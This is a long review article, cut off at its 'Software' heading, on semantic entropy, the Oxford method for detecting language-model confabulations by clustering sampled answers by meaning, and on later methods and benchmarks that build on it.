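# The influence of Sebastian Farquhar's semantic entropy on later research into language-model uncertainty

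## How semantic entropy works and what its authors reported, 2023 to 2024

Semantic entropy measures how unsure a large language model is about its answer to a question. To compute it, researchers ask the model the same question several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and measure how the probability is spread over the groups. The score is low when nearly all the probability falls on one meaning and high when it is spread over many. A high score means the model's answer is more likely to be wrong. Since computing the score doesn't require knowing the right answer, it might be useful for detecting hallucinations, the field's loose name for fluent statements that have no basis in fact.

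Semantic entropy comes from the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group (OATML). *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) defined the method and ran the first tests. Lorenz Kuhn was first author and Sebastian Farquhar last, and the machine-learning conference ICLR named it a "top 25% paper". *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, revised the method and tested it more widely. Farquhar, Jannik Kossen and Kuhn share lead authorship of the *Nature* paper, and Yarin Gal is the senior author, according to the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of AI*.

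### From words to meanings

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Entropy is the usual single measure of the uncertainty in a set of probabilities. It is the sum of −*p* log *p* over all outcomes, which is zero when one outcome is certain and grows as more outcomes become comparably likely.

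Entropy measures uncertainty well for an image classifier, whose possible outputs are mutually exclusive, but in free text the same answer can be worded in many ways. A model that might output either "France's capital is Paris" or "Paris is France's capital" is uncertain only about the wording. Entropy over word sequences, or naive entropy, still treats these as two different answers, so it can be high on questions that the model answers correctly every time.

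Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar's method has three steps. The user first samples several answers, typically ten, from a single unmodified model and records the probability of each.

The method then sorts the answers into clusters. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. The comparison has to include the question, because "Paris" entails nothing on its own, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris." Kuhn and colleagues therefore attached the question to both answers and passed the pair, in both orders, to DeBERTa-large, a fairly small model that classifies pairs of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Each new answer is compared with only one member of each existing cluster, and if it matches none, it starts a new cluster.

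The researchers checked by hand how well the classifier determined whether answers had the same meaning, since this part of the procedure was untried. It was right about 93% and 95% of the time on 300 labelled samples from each of two question sets. They acknowledged that, unlike true sameness of meaning, the classifier's results are not quite transitive because of its errors, so the clusters can depend on the order in which the answers come.

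In the last step the probabilities of the answers in each cluster are added up, and the entropy is taken over clusters. For a question *x*, answers **s** and meaning clusters *c*:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{\mathbf{s} \in c} p(\mathbf{s} \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\, \log p(c \mid x)$$

In an example from the 2023 paper, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over these three strings is 0.94 (using natural logarithms). The first two answers mean the same thing, so semantic entropy combines them into one meaning with probability 0.9, and the entropy drops to 0.33. If the second answer had been "Rome", there would be no answers to combine and both figures would be 0.94.

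### The 2023 test

To test whether the score predicts mistakes, Kuhn and colleagues ran it on openly available OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA, which the models answered without supporting text, and CoQA, which came with a supporting paragraph. An answer counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer.

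The measure was AUROC, which also appears in nearly all later work. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The results for the 30-billion-parameter model were as follows.

| Uncertainty score | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Naive entropy, adjusted for answer length | 0.80 | 0.75 |
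| Number of distinct meanings | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Semantic entropy beats length-adjusted naive entropy by only one to three points. The bottom row shows that on TriviaQA, counting the clusters among ten answers did almost as well as the full calculation, so the probabilities added little beyond the grouping. The model gave an average of 3.9 distinct meanings when it was wrong and 1.9 when it was right.

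The result also depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. The best scores came at an intermediate value of 0.5. At 1.5, many of OPT's answers on CoQA were nonsensical strings of words from the source paragraph, the entailment classifier's accuracy fell to 61%, and length-adjusted naive entropy scored higher than semantic entropy.

In its blog post accompanying the *Nature* paper, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, OATML wrote that it had fixed "subtle bugs" in how its code handled tokenizers, which split text into tokens. The bugs had made the 2023 results "much worse than they would have been otherwise". The table above therefore probably understates the method's performance, though it is hard to tell by how much.

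### What changed in 2024

In the *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues narrowed their aim to detecting confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed determines the output. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one, even though the instructions are identical.

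The estimator also changed between the 2023 and 2024 papers. Nobody can list every meaning a model might produce, so the sum in the definition has to be estimated from the sample. The estimator printed in 2023 took the plain average of −log *p*(*c*) over the clusters found. On the Paris example this returns 1.20 where the true entropy is 0.33, because it gives the unlikely answer London as much weight as Paris. The 2024 estimator rescales the cluster probabilities so that they sum to one and weights each logarithm by its probability, as the definition does. The rescaling is needed because the authors also replace each answer's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long answers don't look improbable merely for being long. After this length normalisation, the cluster totals can exceed one. The authors say that length normalisation has some empirical success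 but little theoretical justification.

OATML reported that the new estimator gave "much better results" in practice. An outside group, Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), reached a similar conclusion in the same month. *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* called the 2023 estimator improper because one can sample sentences from a model but not meanings. The group argued for estimating the distribution over clusters first and then taking its entropy, and found that this scored better. LM-Polygraph, a software toolkit for uncertainty methods, still offers both approaches and defaults to the older, averaging one (*Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy*). Two papers that report a score for "semantic entropy" may therefore have computed different quantities.

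Farquhar and his colleagues also introduced discrete semantic entropy, which ignores token probabilities and uses the share of sampled answers in each cluster. If seven answers out of ten mean Paris and three mean London, the shares are 0.7 and 0.3 and the entropy is 0.61. They needed this version because GPT-4 did not expose its probabilities when they ran their experiments. It works on any system that returns text, and they found that it performed about as well as the standard version. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) calls it "histogram semantic entropy", and *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) calls it "cluster-assignment entropy".

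The models now answered in full sentences, averaging about 96 characters, whereas OPT had produced only short phrases. To judge entailment between these longer answers, the researchers replaced DeBERTa with a prompted general-purpose model, GPT-3.5, because they had found that its judgments agreed well with those of human raters.

### The 2024 results

The main experiment tested 30 combinations of five datasets and six models. It used 400 test questions from each of TriviaQA, SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google queries) and SVAMP (school arithmetic problems). The models were three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral Instruct, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They answered without supporting passages, because they made too few mistakes to study when given one. For each question, the authors sampled ten answers to compute the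 entropy, plus one at low temperature to represent the model's best attempt. GPT-4 graded this last answer against the reference answer.

Besides naive entropy, there were two serious alternatives to semantic entropy, P(True) and a trained classifier. P(True) comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic. They had a model propose an answer, asked it whether that answer was true, and measured the probability it gave to "true". They found that showing the model several of its own sampled answers first helped. Farquhar and colleagues did the same and added up to 20 solved examples to the prompt. The classifier was a logistic regression that predicts from the model's final internal state whether its answer will be right.

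Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for naive entropy and 0.687 for the trained classifier. This lead of nine to ten points is far wider than in 2023, and it held across model families and sizes, with semantic entropy staying between 0.78 and 0.81. The classifier did even worse when its training and test questions came from different datasets, a problem semantic entropy avoids because it needs no training. P(True) seemed to improve as models grew, and the authors said it might become more competitive with very capable ones.

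Semantic entropy's AUROC of 0.79 means that, given one wrong and one right answer, the wrong one has the higher score in 79% of cases. Axios' *Battling AI's error problem* (2024) misread this figure when it reported that the method can tell whether an answer is a confabulation "about 79% of the time". The number of errors a user would catch depends on the threshold for flagging an answer. Farquhar and his colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on the questions that remain after the model declines to answer the most uncertain ones, and semantic entropy did best on both measures.

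Karin Verspoor of RMIT University, who wrote the accompanying commentary in *Nature*, said that using a language model to evaluate a method that relies on language models "does seem circular, and might be biased", as quoted in Scimex's *Could AI help us detect when AI is lying?* The concern has some merit. GPT-3.5 decided which answers meant the same, and GPT-4 decided whether an answer meant the same as the reference. If the two models share biases in judging meaning, the evaluation would favour semantic entropy over its rivals. Farquhar and his colleagues compared GPT-4's grades with human ones and chose GPT-4 because it agreed best with the human graders, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

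Farquhar and his colleagues also concluded that confabulations, which are arbitrary mistakes, must be a main category of error. They reasoned that the trained classifier could in principle detect any kind of mistake, yet it did worse than semantic entropy, which detects only arbitrary ones. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the classifier was a logistic regression fitted to 400 examples per dataset and could have lost for simpler reasons, such as too little training data.

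Longer texts needed extra steps because resampled sentences can differ even when no fact is in doubt. In a biography, for example, the model may write about the subject's family the first time and career the next. Farquhar and colleagues had a language model split each text into single factual claims and, for each claim, write six questions that it could answer. The original model then answered every question three times without seeing the claim. Each claim's score was the entropy of those answers together with the original claim, averaged over the six questions.

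Farquhar and his colleagues tested discrete semantic entropy on biographies that GPT-4 had written of 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but little other coverage. The biographies yielded 150 claims, of which 45 were false. Discrete semantic entropy beat both an adapted version of P(True) and simply asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, although P(True) was slightly more accurate once the most doubtful fifth of the claims was excluded. With only 45 false claims, the test is closer to a demonstration than a measurement. The researchers identified the question-writing step as the main source of the method's mistakes.

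### What the authors said it would miss

Semantic entropy measures disagreement between answers, so it cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time. If the model in the sotorasib example had always named the wrong variant, the entropy would have been close to zero and the answer would have passed as reliable. Farquhar and colleagues listed the cases they do not cover: false beliefs absorbed from training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and models that mislead the user in pursuit of a reward. Kuhn and colleagues had already excluded deception in 2023. Farquhar told the University of Oxford that the most dangerous failures come when a system "does something bad but is confident and systematic". In Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another’s Lies?*, Verspoor estimated that the paper covers "one little corner of this space". Other researchers have since tested how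 much this limitation matters in practice.

Clustering can separate answers that should be grouped together or merge answers that should be kept apart. When the question was the launch date of BSkyB's digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The entailment judge put them in separate clusters because the year alone does not entail the exact date, so a harmless difference in precision was counted as uncertainty. For a question about which organ encephalitis inflames, the system merged "brain" with "central nervous system". No fixed rule settles such cases, because the right level of detail depends on what the person asking wants to know. OATML advised users to check real examples from their own use before putting the method into production.

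Semantic entropy requires sampling several answers and comparing them. OATML estimates that this takes roughly ten times as much computation as a plain answer, even though the group considers about five samples plenty. Farquhar told Axios that this would be a problem for some applications but is "totally worth it" for others. A good deal of later work has tried to reduce the computation required.

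## Methods that replaced sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity, 2023 to 2026

Another line of work still relied on sampling but tried to improve the score by changing the clustering step. Semantic entropy puts two answers either in the same cluster or in different ones, so a slightly different answer can add as much uncertainty as an unrelated one. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, illustrate this with "apple", "granny smith" and "house". If the three fall in separate clusters, an apple counts as no closer to a granny smith than to a house. The same problem appears in real data in the *Nature* paper, where the BSkyB launch dates "1998" and "1 October 1998" counted as completely different answers.

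The usual remedy is to give every pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1 and compute the uncertainty from all the similarities. Suppose a model gives three equally likely answers. The first two have a similarity of 0.8, and the third has a similarity of 0 to both. Discrete semantic entropy must either merge the first two, giving an entropy of 0.64, or keep them apart, giving 1.10.

Two alternatives appeared in 2023. Zhen Lin, Shubhendu Trivedi and Jimeng Sun treated the sampled answers as points in a graph, joined by lines weighted by similarity. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives formulas for the three scores they derived from the graph: the average dissimilarity over all pairs, a measure of how far the answers lie from their common centre, and a soft count of meanings. The soft count is 2.1 in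 the three-answer case, where counting clusters gives either 2 or 3. Jinhao Duan and colleagues introduced SAR ("shifting attention to relevance"), which uses token probabilities. According to *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025), SAR pools the probabilities of words or whole answers by similarity and reduces the influence of irrelevant words and poor samples.

### Kernel language entropy

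The best-known of these methods is kernel language entropy. Two members of the original semantic entropy team, Jannik Kossen and Yarin Gal, wrote the paper with Alexander Nikitin and Pekka Marttinen of Aalto University.

After sampling, an entailment model compares every pair of answers in both directions. Each direction scores 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, and the sum is the weight of the edge between the two answers. The two BSkyB dates would score 1.5 out of 2, because the full date entails the year, but the year neither entails nor contradicts the full date.

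The next step turns the graph into a matrix of similarities. If *W* is the table of weights and *D* is a diagonal matrix holding each answer's total weight, the heat kernel is

$$K_t = e^{-tL}, \qquad L = D - W$$

The matrix entry for two answers is the amount of heat that would pass from one to the other if the first were heated and the heat flowed along the lines for a time *t*. Two answers with a weak direct link can still be similar if both have strong links to a third. When *t* is close to zero, almost no heat moves and all the answers count as different, but when it is very large, the heat evens out and all connected answers count as the same. Nikitin and his colleagues chose a value in between, using either simulated graphs or 100 validation questions per dataset, and the two approaches worked about equally well. They then rescaled the matrix so that its diagonal entries were equal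 and summed to 1 (a trace of 1).

The score is the von Neumann entropy of this matrix, a quantity borrowed from quantum physics. It is the ordinary entropy formula applied to the matrix's eigenvalues λ, which here measure how much of the total weight lies along each independent direction of meaning:

$$KLE(x) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

The eigenvalues are never negative and they sum to 1, so the formula can treat them like probabilities.

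To see the effect, skip the graph and put the similarity *s* of the first two answers in the three-answer case straight into the matrix:

$$K = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & s & 0 \\ s & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/3, (1 − *s*)/3 and 1/3. At a similarity of 0, all three are 0.33 and the score is 1.10. At 0.8, they are 0.60, 0.07 and 0.33, and the score falls to 0.85. At 1, they are 0.67, 0 and 0.33, and the score is 0.64. Discrete semantic entropy gives 1.10 if it puts the first two answers in separate clusters and 0.64 if it merges them, while kernel language entropy can also give the values in between.

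Nikitin and his colleagues formalized this observation by proving that, for any way of clustering the answers, there is a matrix whose von Neumann entropy equals the semantic entropy. Their proof gives each cluster its own block of the matrix, where every entry is the cluster's probability divided by the number of answers in that cluster. The block's only nonzero eigenvalue is the cluster's probability, so the matrix's von Neumann entropy is the entropy over cluster probabilities, which is the semantic entropy.

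They tested the method on 60 pairs of models and datasets, using twelve models and the same five question sets as the *Nature* paper. The heat-kernel version won more comparisons than it lost against each rival. On Llama 2 70B Chat, its AUROC averaged about 0.79 over the five datasets, compared with 0.70 for semantic entropy and 0.77 for P(True). Each individual result has a standard error of about 0.03. In the detailed results for the two largest models, semantic entropy beat the heat-kernel version only with Falcon 40B on Natural Questions, by 0.78 to 0.76.

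Both entropies used DeBERTa to judge entailment, so the comparison between them is fair in that respect. But semantic entropy did much worse in this comparison than in the *Nature* paper, where it was well ahead of P(True). That paper used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment, so a weaker judge may explain part of the difference.

### When every answer is its own cluster

Nguyen and his colleagues pointed out that discrete semantic entropy carries no information when every answer falls into its own cluster. With ten answers, each cluster has a share of 0.1 and the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30, whether the answers are close paraphrases or have nothing in common. The group argued that this happens more often with newer models because they write longer answers. On common question sets, Llama 2 7B averaged 2.3 words per answer, compared with 4.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. The number of clusters also rose with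 answer length, with a rank correlation of 0.83 on SQuAD.

Longer answers seem to be a problem mainly when the entailment model is too strict about differences in wording. The answers in the *Nature* paper were full sentences, yet semantic entropy did well there with GPT-3.5 used to judge entailment.

Semantic nearest neighbor entropy, the group's replacement, does away with clusters. It takes *n* answers *a*, a similarity function *f* and a scale factor τ. For each answer it adds up the closeness to every answer, itself included, and the score is minus the average logarithm of these sums:

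$$S_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{f(a_i, a_j)/\tau}, \qquad SNNE = -\frac{\log S_1 + \dots + \log S_n}{n}$$

The exponential gives close answers more weight than distant ones, which limits the influence of a single odd answer. In the three-answer case with τ = 1, the score is −1.55 when the similarity between the first two answers is 0, −1.71 when it is 0.8 and −1.76 when it is 1. The negative sign doesn't affect AUROC, which depends only on how the score ranks the questions.

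On five question sets, the new score averaged 0.83 with Llama 3.1 8B, against 0.79 for discrete semantic entropy. With Llama 2 7B, whose answers were shorter, it led by only 0.01, which fits the argument about length. The black-box version of kernel language entropy did slightly worse than discrete semantic entropy with four of the six models and tied with the other two. This conflicts with the 2024 result, and Nguyen and his colleagues did not establish why.

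Kernel language entropy did better when the evaluation moved from questions to summaries. The summary tests used the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much the average quality of the remaining outputs rises as the most uncertain ones are discarded. Random discarding scores 0 and ideal discarding scores 1. With Phi-3-mini, discrete semantic entropy reached 0.37, kernel language entropy 0.56 and the new score 0.64.

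It is less clear that the formula explains this lead. The group measured similarity with ROUGE-L, which is based on shared sequences of words, although semantic entropy was meant to avoid measuring wording. When they used an entailment model instead, the score on summaries fell from 0.64 to 0.57, almost level with kernel language entropy. On the question sets, they also used word overlap to judge whether answers were correct, and this could favour an uncertainty score based on word overlap.

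With the scale factor τ set to 100, the formula ranks questions almost exactly as the plain average of the pairwise similarities would. Yet it scored 0.83 on Llama 3.1 8B, while the paper's own average-overlap baseline scored 0.79, and the paper doesn't explain the gap.

### Embeddings and hierarchies

Similarities can also come from a sentence encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings (their cosine similarity) indicates how close the texts are in meaning. Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, defined uncertainty as 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers, with no clustering. They showed that mutual entailment can fail on trivial differences. In their example, one answer says that mitochondria produce energy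 for the cells, and another says that they provide energy to cells "in the body". DeBERTa did not classify the two answers as entailing each other, although their cosine similarity was 0.97.

The embedding score matched or beat semantic entropy on all nine combinations of models and datasets, partly because it was more lenient. With Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, at each method's best threshold, it accepted 78% of the correct answers and 26% of the wrong ones, while semantic entropy accepted 65% and 17%.

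Embedding-based scores can be too lenient because contradictory answers can also have similar embeddings. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Joseph Hoche, Quentin Guimard and Gianni Franchi took correct answers, changed only the key fact, and found that an ordinary encoder still gave the pairs an average similarity of 0.91. For the sotorasib question from the *Nature* paper, an encoder would probably rate the two neighbouring protein variants as nearly identical, so the uncertainty score would be low when it should be high. Wang and Zhang found that entailment-based scores generally beat embedding-based ones.

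*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Thayasivam, 2026) kept the clusters but formed them from embeddings instead of entailment. The method groups answers around typical examples and chooses the number of clusters by how compact and well separated they are. Thayasivam describes the results as competitive, with "limited degradation" from replacing entailment, and says the main benefit is that users can inspect the clusters.

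*SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) returned to entailment and added levels of grouping. Its measure, semantic structural entropy, arranges the answers in a tree, with small groups inside larger ones. The algorithm repeatedly merges or combines neighbouring branches, choosing the step that most reduces the entropy of a random walk over the answers. It stops when no step lowers the entropy further or the tree reaches a set height. Answers with a clear structure compress well and get a low score. Across 20 pairs of models and datasets, the method beat semantic entropy by an average of 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the model, and it also beat kernel language entropy.

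The group also scored 7,407 claims in longer texts written by DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Discrete semantic entropy came second in all four of these tests, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.85, compared with 0.81 to 0.86 for the new method.

### What "generalises" proves

The papers on kernel language entropy, semantic nearest neighbor entropy and semantic structural entropy each prove that their method generalises semantic entropy. Each proof takes the clusters as given and uses similarities that make the new formula equal semantic entropy. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, set the similarity to τ log(1/*n*) within a cluster and to minus infinity between clusters. The sum for each answer then equals its cluster's share of the answers, so the formula reduces to discrete semantic entropy. Zhao and colleagues construct a graph whose points represent the clusters and limit the tree to one layer.

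These theorems prove that the new formulas can separate cases that semantic entropy treats alike, as the score of 0.85 in the three-answer case illustrates. The best choice of similarities also can't do worse than semantic entropy, since semantic entropy is one of the choices. But the theorems don't identify the best choice, and they don't cover the word overlaps or DeBERTa verdicts that people use in practice. The finer distinctions also may not help to detect errors. If a question has one right answer, "1912" and "1913" can't both be correct, however similar they are, so it is reasonable to treat them as wholly different. Nguyen's results for kernel language entropy show that a more general method can score lower than its own special case.

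In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Li and Du (2026) generalized kernel language entropy in turn, replacing von Neumann entropy with Rényi entropy, a family of measures with an adjustable order. Rényi entropy equals von Neumann entropy at order 1 and gives less weight to small eigenvalues at higher orders. The best order had to be found by experiment, and in their tests with a small Llama model, order 2 worked best on all four datasets.

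The original clustering depends on the order in which the answers arrive. Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, replaced it with spectral clustering, which considers all the pairwise entailment verdicts at once. Liu proved that if the entailment judge makes random errors at fixed rates, the estimated entropy converges to the true value as the number of texts grows. The generalisation theorems offer no such guarantee of accuracy. However, Liu's guarantee covers the measurement of variability, not the detection of wrong answers, and it applies to large samples, while most users draw about ten answers.

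The experiments offer more direct evidence than the theorems, but the baselines differ greatly between papers. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the same five question sets.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy (heat kernel) | New method in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikitin and colleagues, Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 (the same method) |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
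| Zhao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Semantic entropy scored 0.79 in one test of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.63 in another, a gap larger than any improvement in the table. One research group graded answers by word overlap and the other with GPT-5-mini, and they may have used different versions of the model. Each new method beat semantic entropy in the paper that introduced it, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the set-up.

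### Changing the comparison instead of the formula

All these scores depend on how well a separate step compares two answers. For this reason, *Position* (2026), which argues that uncertainty estimation for language models amounts to clustering, classes kernel language entropy and semantic nearest neighbor entropy as clustering methods alongside semantic entropy. Hoche and colleagues tested this dependence on comparison by splitting each method into a part that compares answers and a part that turns the comparisons into a score, then replacing only the first part.

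They trained the replacement on repeated answers from Llama 3.1 8B, which another model had marked as right or wrong. The encoder read each answer with its question and learned to place two right answers to the same question close together, because they should mean the same thing, and a right and a wrong answer far apart. The team tested it on six other models and six other datasets, half of them involving images. These are the average AUROCs over 18 combinations.

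| Score | Off-the-shelf entailment model | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Kernel language entropy (heat kernel) | 0.677 | 0.756 |

With the ordinary entailment model, replacing semantic entropy with kernel language entropy gained 0.067, while keeping semantic entropy and improving how meanings were compared gained 0.116. With the better comparison, using degrees of similarity still helped, but only by 0.030. The objection to all-or-nothing clusters therefore holds up, though in this test it mattered less than the quality of the judgments about meaning. Farquhar and colleagues had found that changing the entailment model made little difference. Hoche and colleagues reply that none of the available models suited the task.

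Unlike the original semantic entropy, the trained encoder needs examples marked as right or wrong, although these can come from a different model and dataset. The largest gains came on two datasets where semantic entropy had scored unusually low with the off-the-shelf model. It had scored 0.49 on WebQuestions, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.58 on TriviaQA. On the other four datasets, the new encoder raised semantic entropy's score by between 0.03 and 0.09.

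## Cheaper versions and adoption in software, surveys and applied work

The similarity-based methods score the sampled answers differently, but they still need the samples. Comparing the answers adds more computation. For ten answers, the original clustering procedure makes from nine comparisons, if all the answers agree, to 45, if all differ, each in both directions. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, called the extra generations "a major hurdle" to practical use. Researchers have tried to avoid sampling altogether, to use fewer samples, and to correct the errors that small samples cause.

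### Predicting the score from one answer

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The Oxford group, which again included Jannik Kossen and Yarin Gal, trained probes to predict whether a question's semantic entropy would be high or low. Once trained, a probe needs only one answer from the model.

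The training labels come from semantic entropy. For each training question, the researchers had the model write its most likely answer and saved a hidden state. They then sampled ten more answers and computed discrete semantic entropy. They split the scores into "high" and "low" at the threshold that kept the scores on each side as close as possible to that side's average, then trained a logistic regression to predict the label from the hidden state. This doesn't require knowing the right answers, so any collection of questions would do. The researchers used 2,000 examples for short answers and 1,000 for full sentences.

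On short answers, the probes predicted the labels with AUROCs of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Some of the highest values probably overstate how well the method works. The probe for Llama 2 7B did very well on BioASQ even when it read an early layer, and Kossen and colleagues suspect that this is because the dataset has many yes-no questions. Answers to such questions have few possible meanings, so a probe can do well just by recognising this type of question.

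Another test gives better evidence that the probes track uncertainty. The group added a supporting passage to each TriviaQA question, which made the questions much easier. Llama 2 7B's average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, previously concentrated around 0.9, fell as well, although its training data had included no passages. Probes worked almost as well on the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, so a system could decline a question without generating an answer.

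The group compared the probes' ability to detect wrong answers with that of accuracy probes, which learn directly from answers marked right or wrong. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the two performed about equally. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the entropy probes ranged from 2.0 AUROC points worse to 2.8 points better. When the test questions came from other datasets, the entropy probes did better in all six combinations, by 2.2 to 10.5 points.

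Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to predict than correctness from a model's hidden states because uncertainty is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts outside it. Accuracy probes may also learn shortcuts that don't carry over from one dataset to another, such as which subjects the model does badly on.

The probes performed worse than full semantic entropy, naive entropy and P(True) on new datasets, though the paper shows this only in charts, not tables. Probes also require access to hidden states, so they cannot be used on many commercial models where discrete semantic entropy can. Because a probe is trained to predict semantic entropy, it should be just as likely to miss errors that the model repeats every time.

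### Getting more from each sample

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, by Kamil Ciosek, Nicolò Felicioni and Sina Ghiassian of Spotify, estimates semantic entropy from fewer samples. Its estimator uses the probability of each sampled answer, which discrete semantic entropy ignores. If two samples return "Paris" and "It's Paris", discrete semantic entropy is zero, however probable the two answers were. If their probabilities were 0.5 and 0.4, the meaning "Paris" has a probability of at least 0.9 and the true entropy is probably low. If they were 0.05 and 0.04, the two answers account for only 9% of the total probability, and the true entropy could be high.

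The estimator starts with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent beliefs about unknown proportions, and updates it with the number of answers in each cluster. It then excludes any distribution that gives a meaning less probability than the combined probability of the distinct answers already seen with that meaning. The score is the average entropy of the remaining distributions. The number of possible meanings for a question is unknown, so the estimator learns typical numbers from 200 training questions.

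This approach also measures how uncertain the entropy estimate is. The system can keep sampling until that uncertainty falls below a chosen limit, so it draws fewer samples for easy questions than for hard ones.

Ciosek and colleagues tested three models on four datasets. With two samples per question, their estimator's AUROC averaged 0.75 over the twelve combinations, compared with 0.68 for discrete semantic entropy. With five samples, the figures were 0.78 and 0.76, so the estimator is most useful when there are very few samples. With adaptive sampling, it needed 41% fewer samples on average to match the original method's detection quality.

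Other methods still scored higher in some tests. With two samples from Mistral, P(True) scored 0.73 on Natural Questions, against 0.71 for the new estimator. On SQuAD, the probability of a single answer scored 0.70, against the estimator's 0.67. The estimator also needs token probabilities, so it can't replace the discrete version when a provider returns only text.

### Correcting for meanings the sample misses

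*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) showed that, in the text-only case, discrete semantic entropy is usually too low with the sample sizes people use, as statistical theory predicts.

The earlier example of Paris at 0.9 and London at 0.1 shows why. The true entropy is 0.33. Five samples will miss London 59% of the time, and the estimate is then zero. If London appears once, its share is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.50, which is too high. These overestimates don't offset the zeros, and the average estimate is 0.22. The average is too low for any set of meanings because the entropy formula is concave, so random variation in the shares lowers the average entropy.

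Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings. One of their solutions, the Good-Turing estimator, uses the number of species seen exactly once. Many single sightings suggest that many species remain unseen. If *n* answers include *f* meanings that appear once, the estimated coverage is

$$C = 1 - \frac{f}{n}$$

McCabe and colleagues estimate the total number of meanings, which they call the semantic alphabet size, by dividing the number of observed meanings by the coverage, *C*. If six of ten answers are Paris, two are London, one is Rome and one is Lyon, the coverage is 0.8, so the estimated total is 4 / 0.8 = 5 meanings.

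The corrected entropy first multiplies each observed share *p* by the coverage, which leaves some probability for unseen meanings:

$$\hat{H} = -\sum_i \frac{C p_i \log (C p_i)}{1 - (1 - C p_i)^n}$$

The denominator is the chance that a meaning with that probability would appear at least once in *n* answers. Dividing by it gives more weight to rare meanings, to account for similar ones that the sample missed. In the ten-answer example, this raises the entropy from 1.09 to 1.42.

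The Good-Turing estimate fails when every answer has its own meaning, because the estimated coverage is then zero. It also changes nothing when no meaning appears exactly once. McCabe and colleagues therefore combined it with the soft count of meanings that Lin, Trivedi and Sun had derived from a similarity graph. They used the soft count alone when the estimated coverage was zero and the larger of the two estimates otherwise.

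They tested five models of up to 12 billion parameters on four datasets, using semantic entropy computed from 100 samples as the reference. The correction brought the ten-sample estimate closer to the reference in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. On BioASQ, for example, it reduced the mean squared error from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83.

The corrected entropy ranked above the other versions of semantic entropy at detecting errors, including the one that uses token probabilities. Its greater accuracy did not guarantee this, since a correction that raised every score equally would leave the AUROC unchanged. The two estimates of the number of meanings did better still, and shared the top group with kernel language entropy. Kuhn and colleagues had found in 2023 that counting clusters worked nearly as well as the full calculation. The new result suggests that a better count can replace the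 entropy.

The ranking also conflicts with an earlier result on similarity-based methods. Nguyen and colleagues had found that semantic nearest neighbor entropy performed better than kernel language entropy, but McCabe and colleagues found that it performed much worse.

### Software

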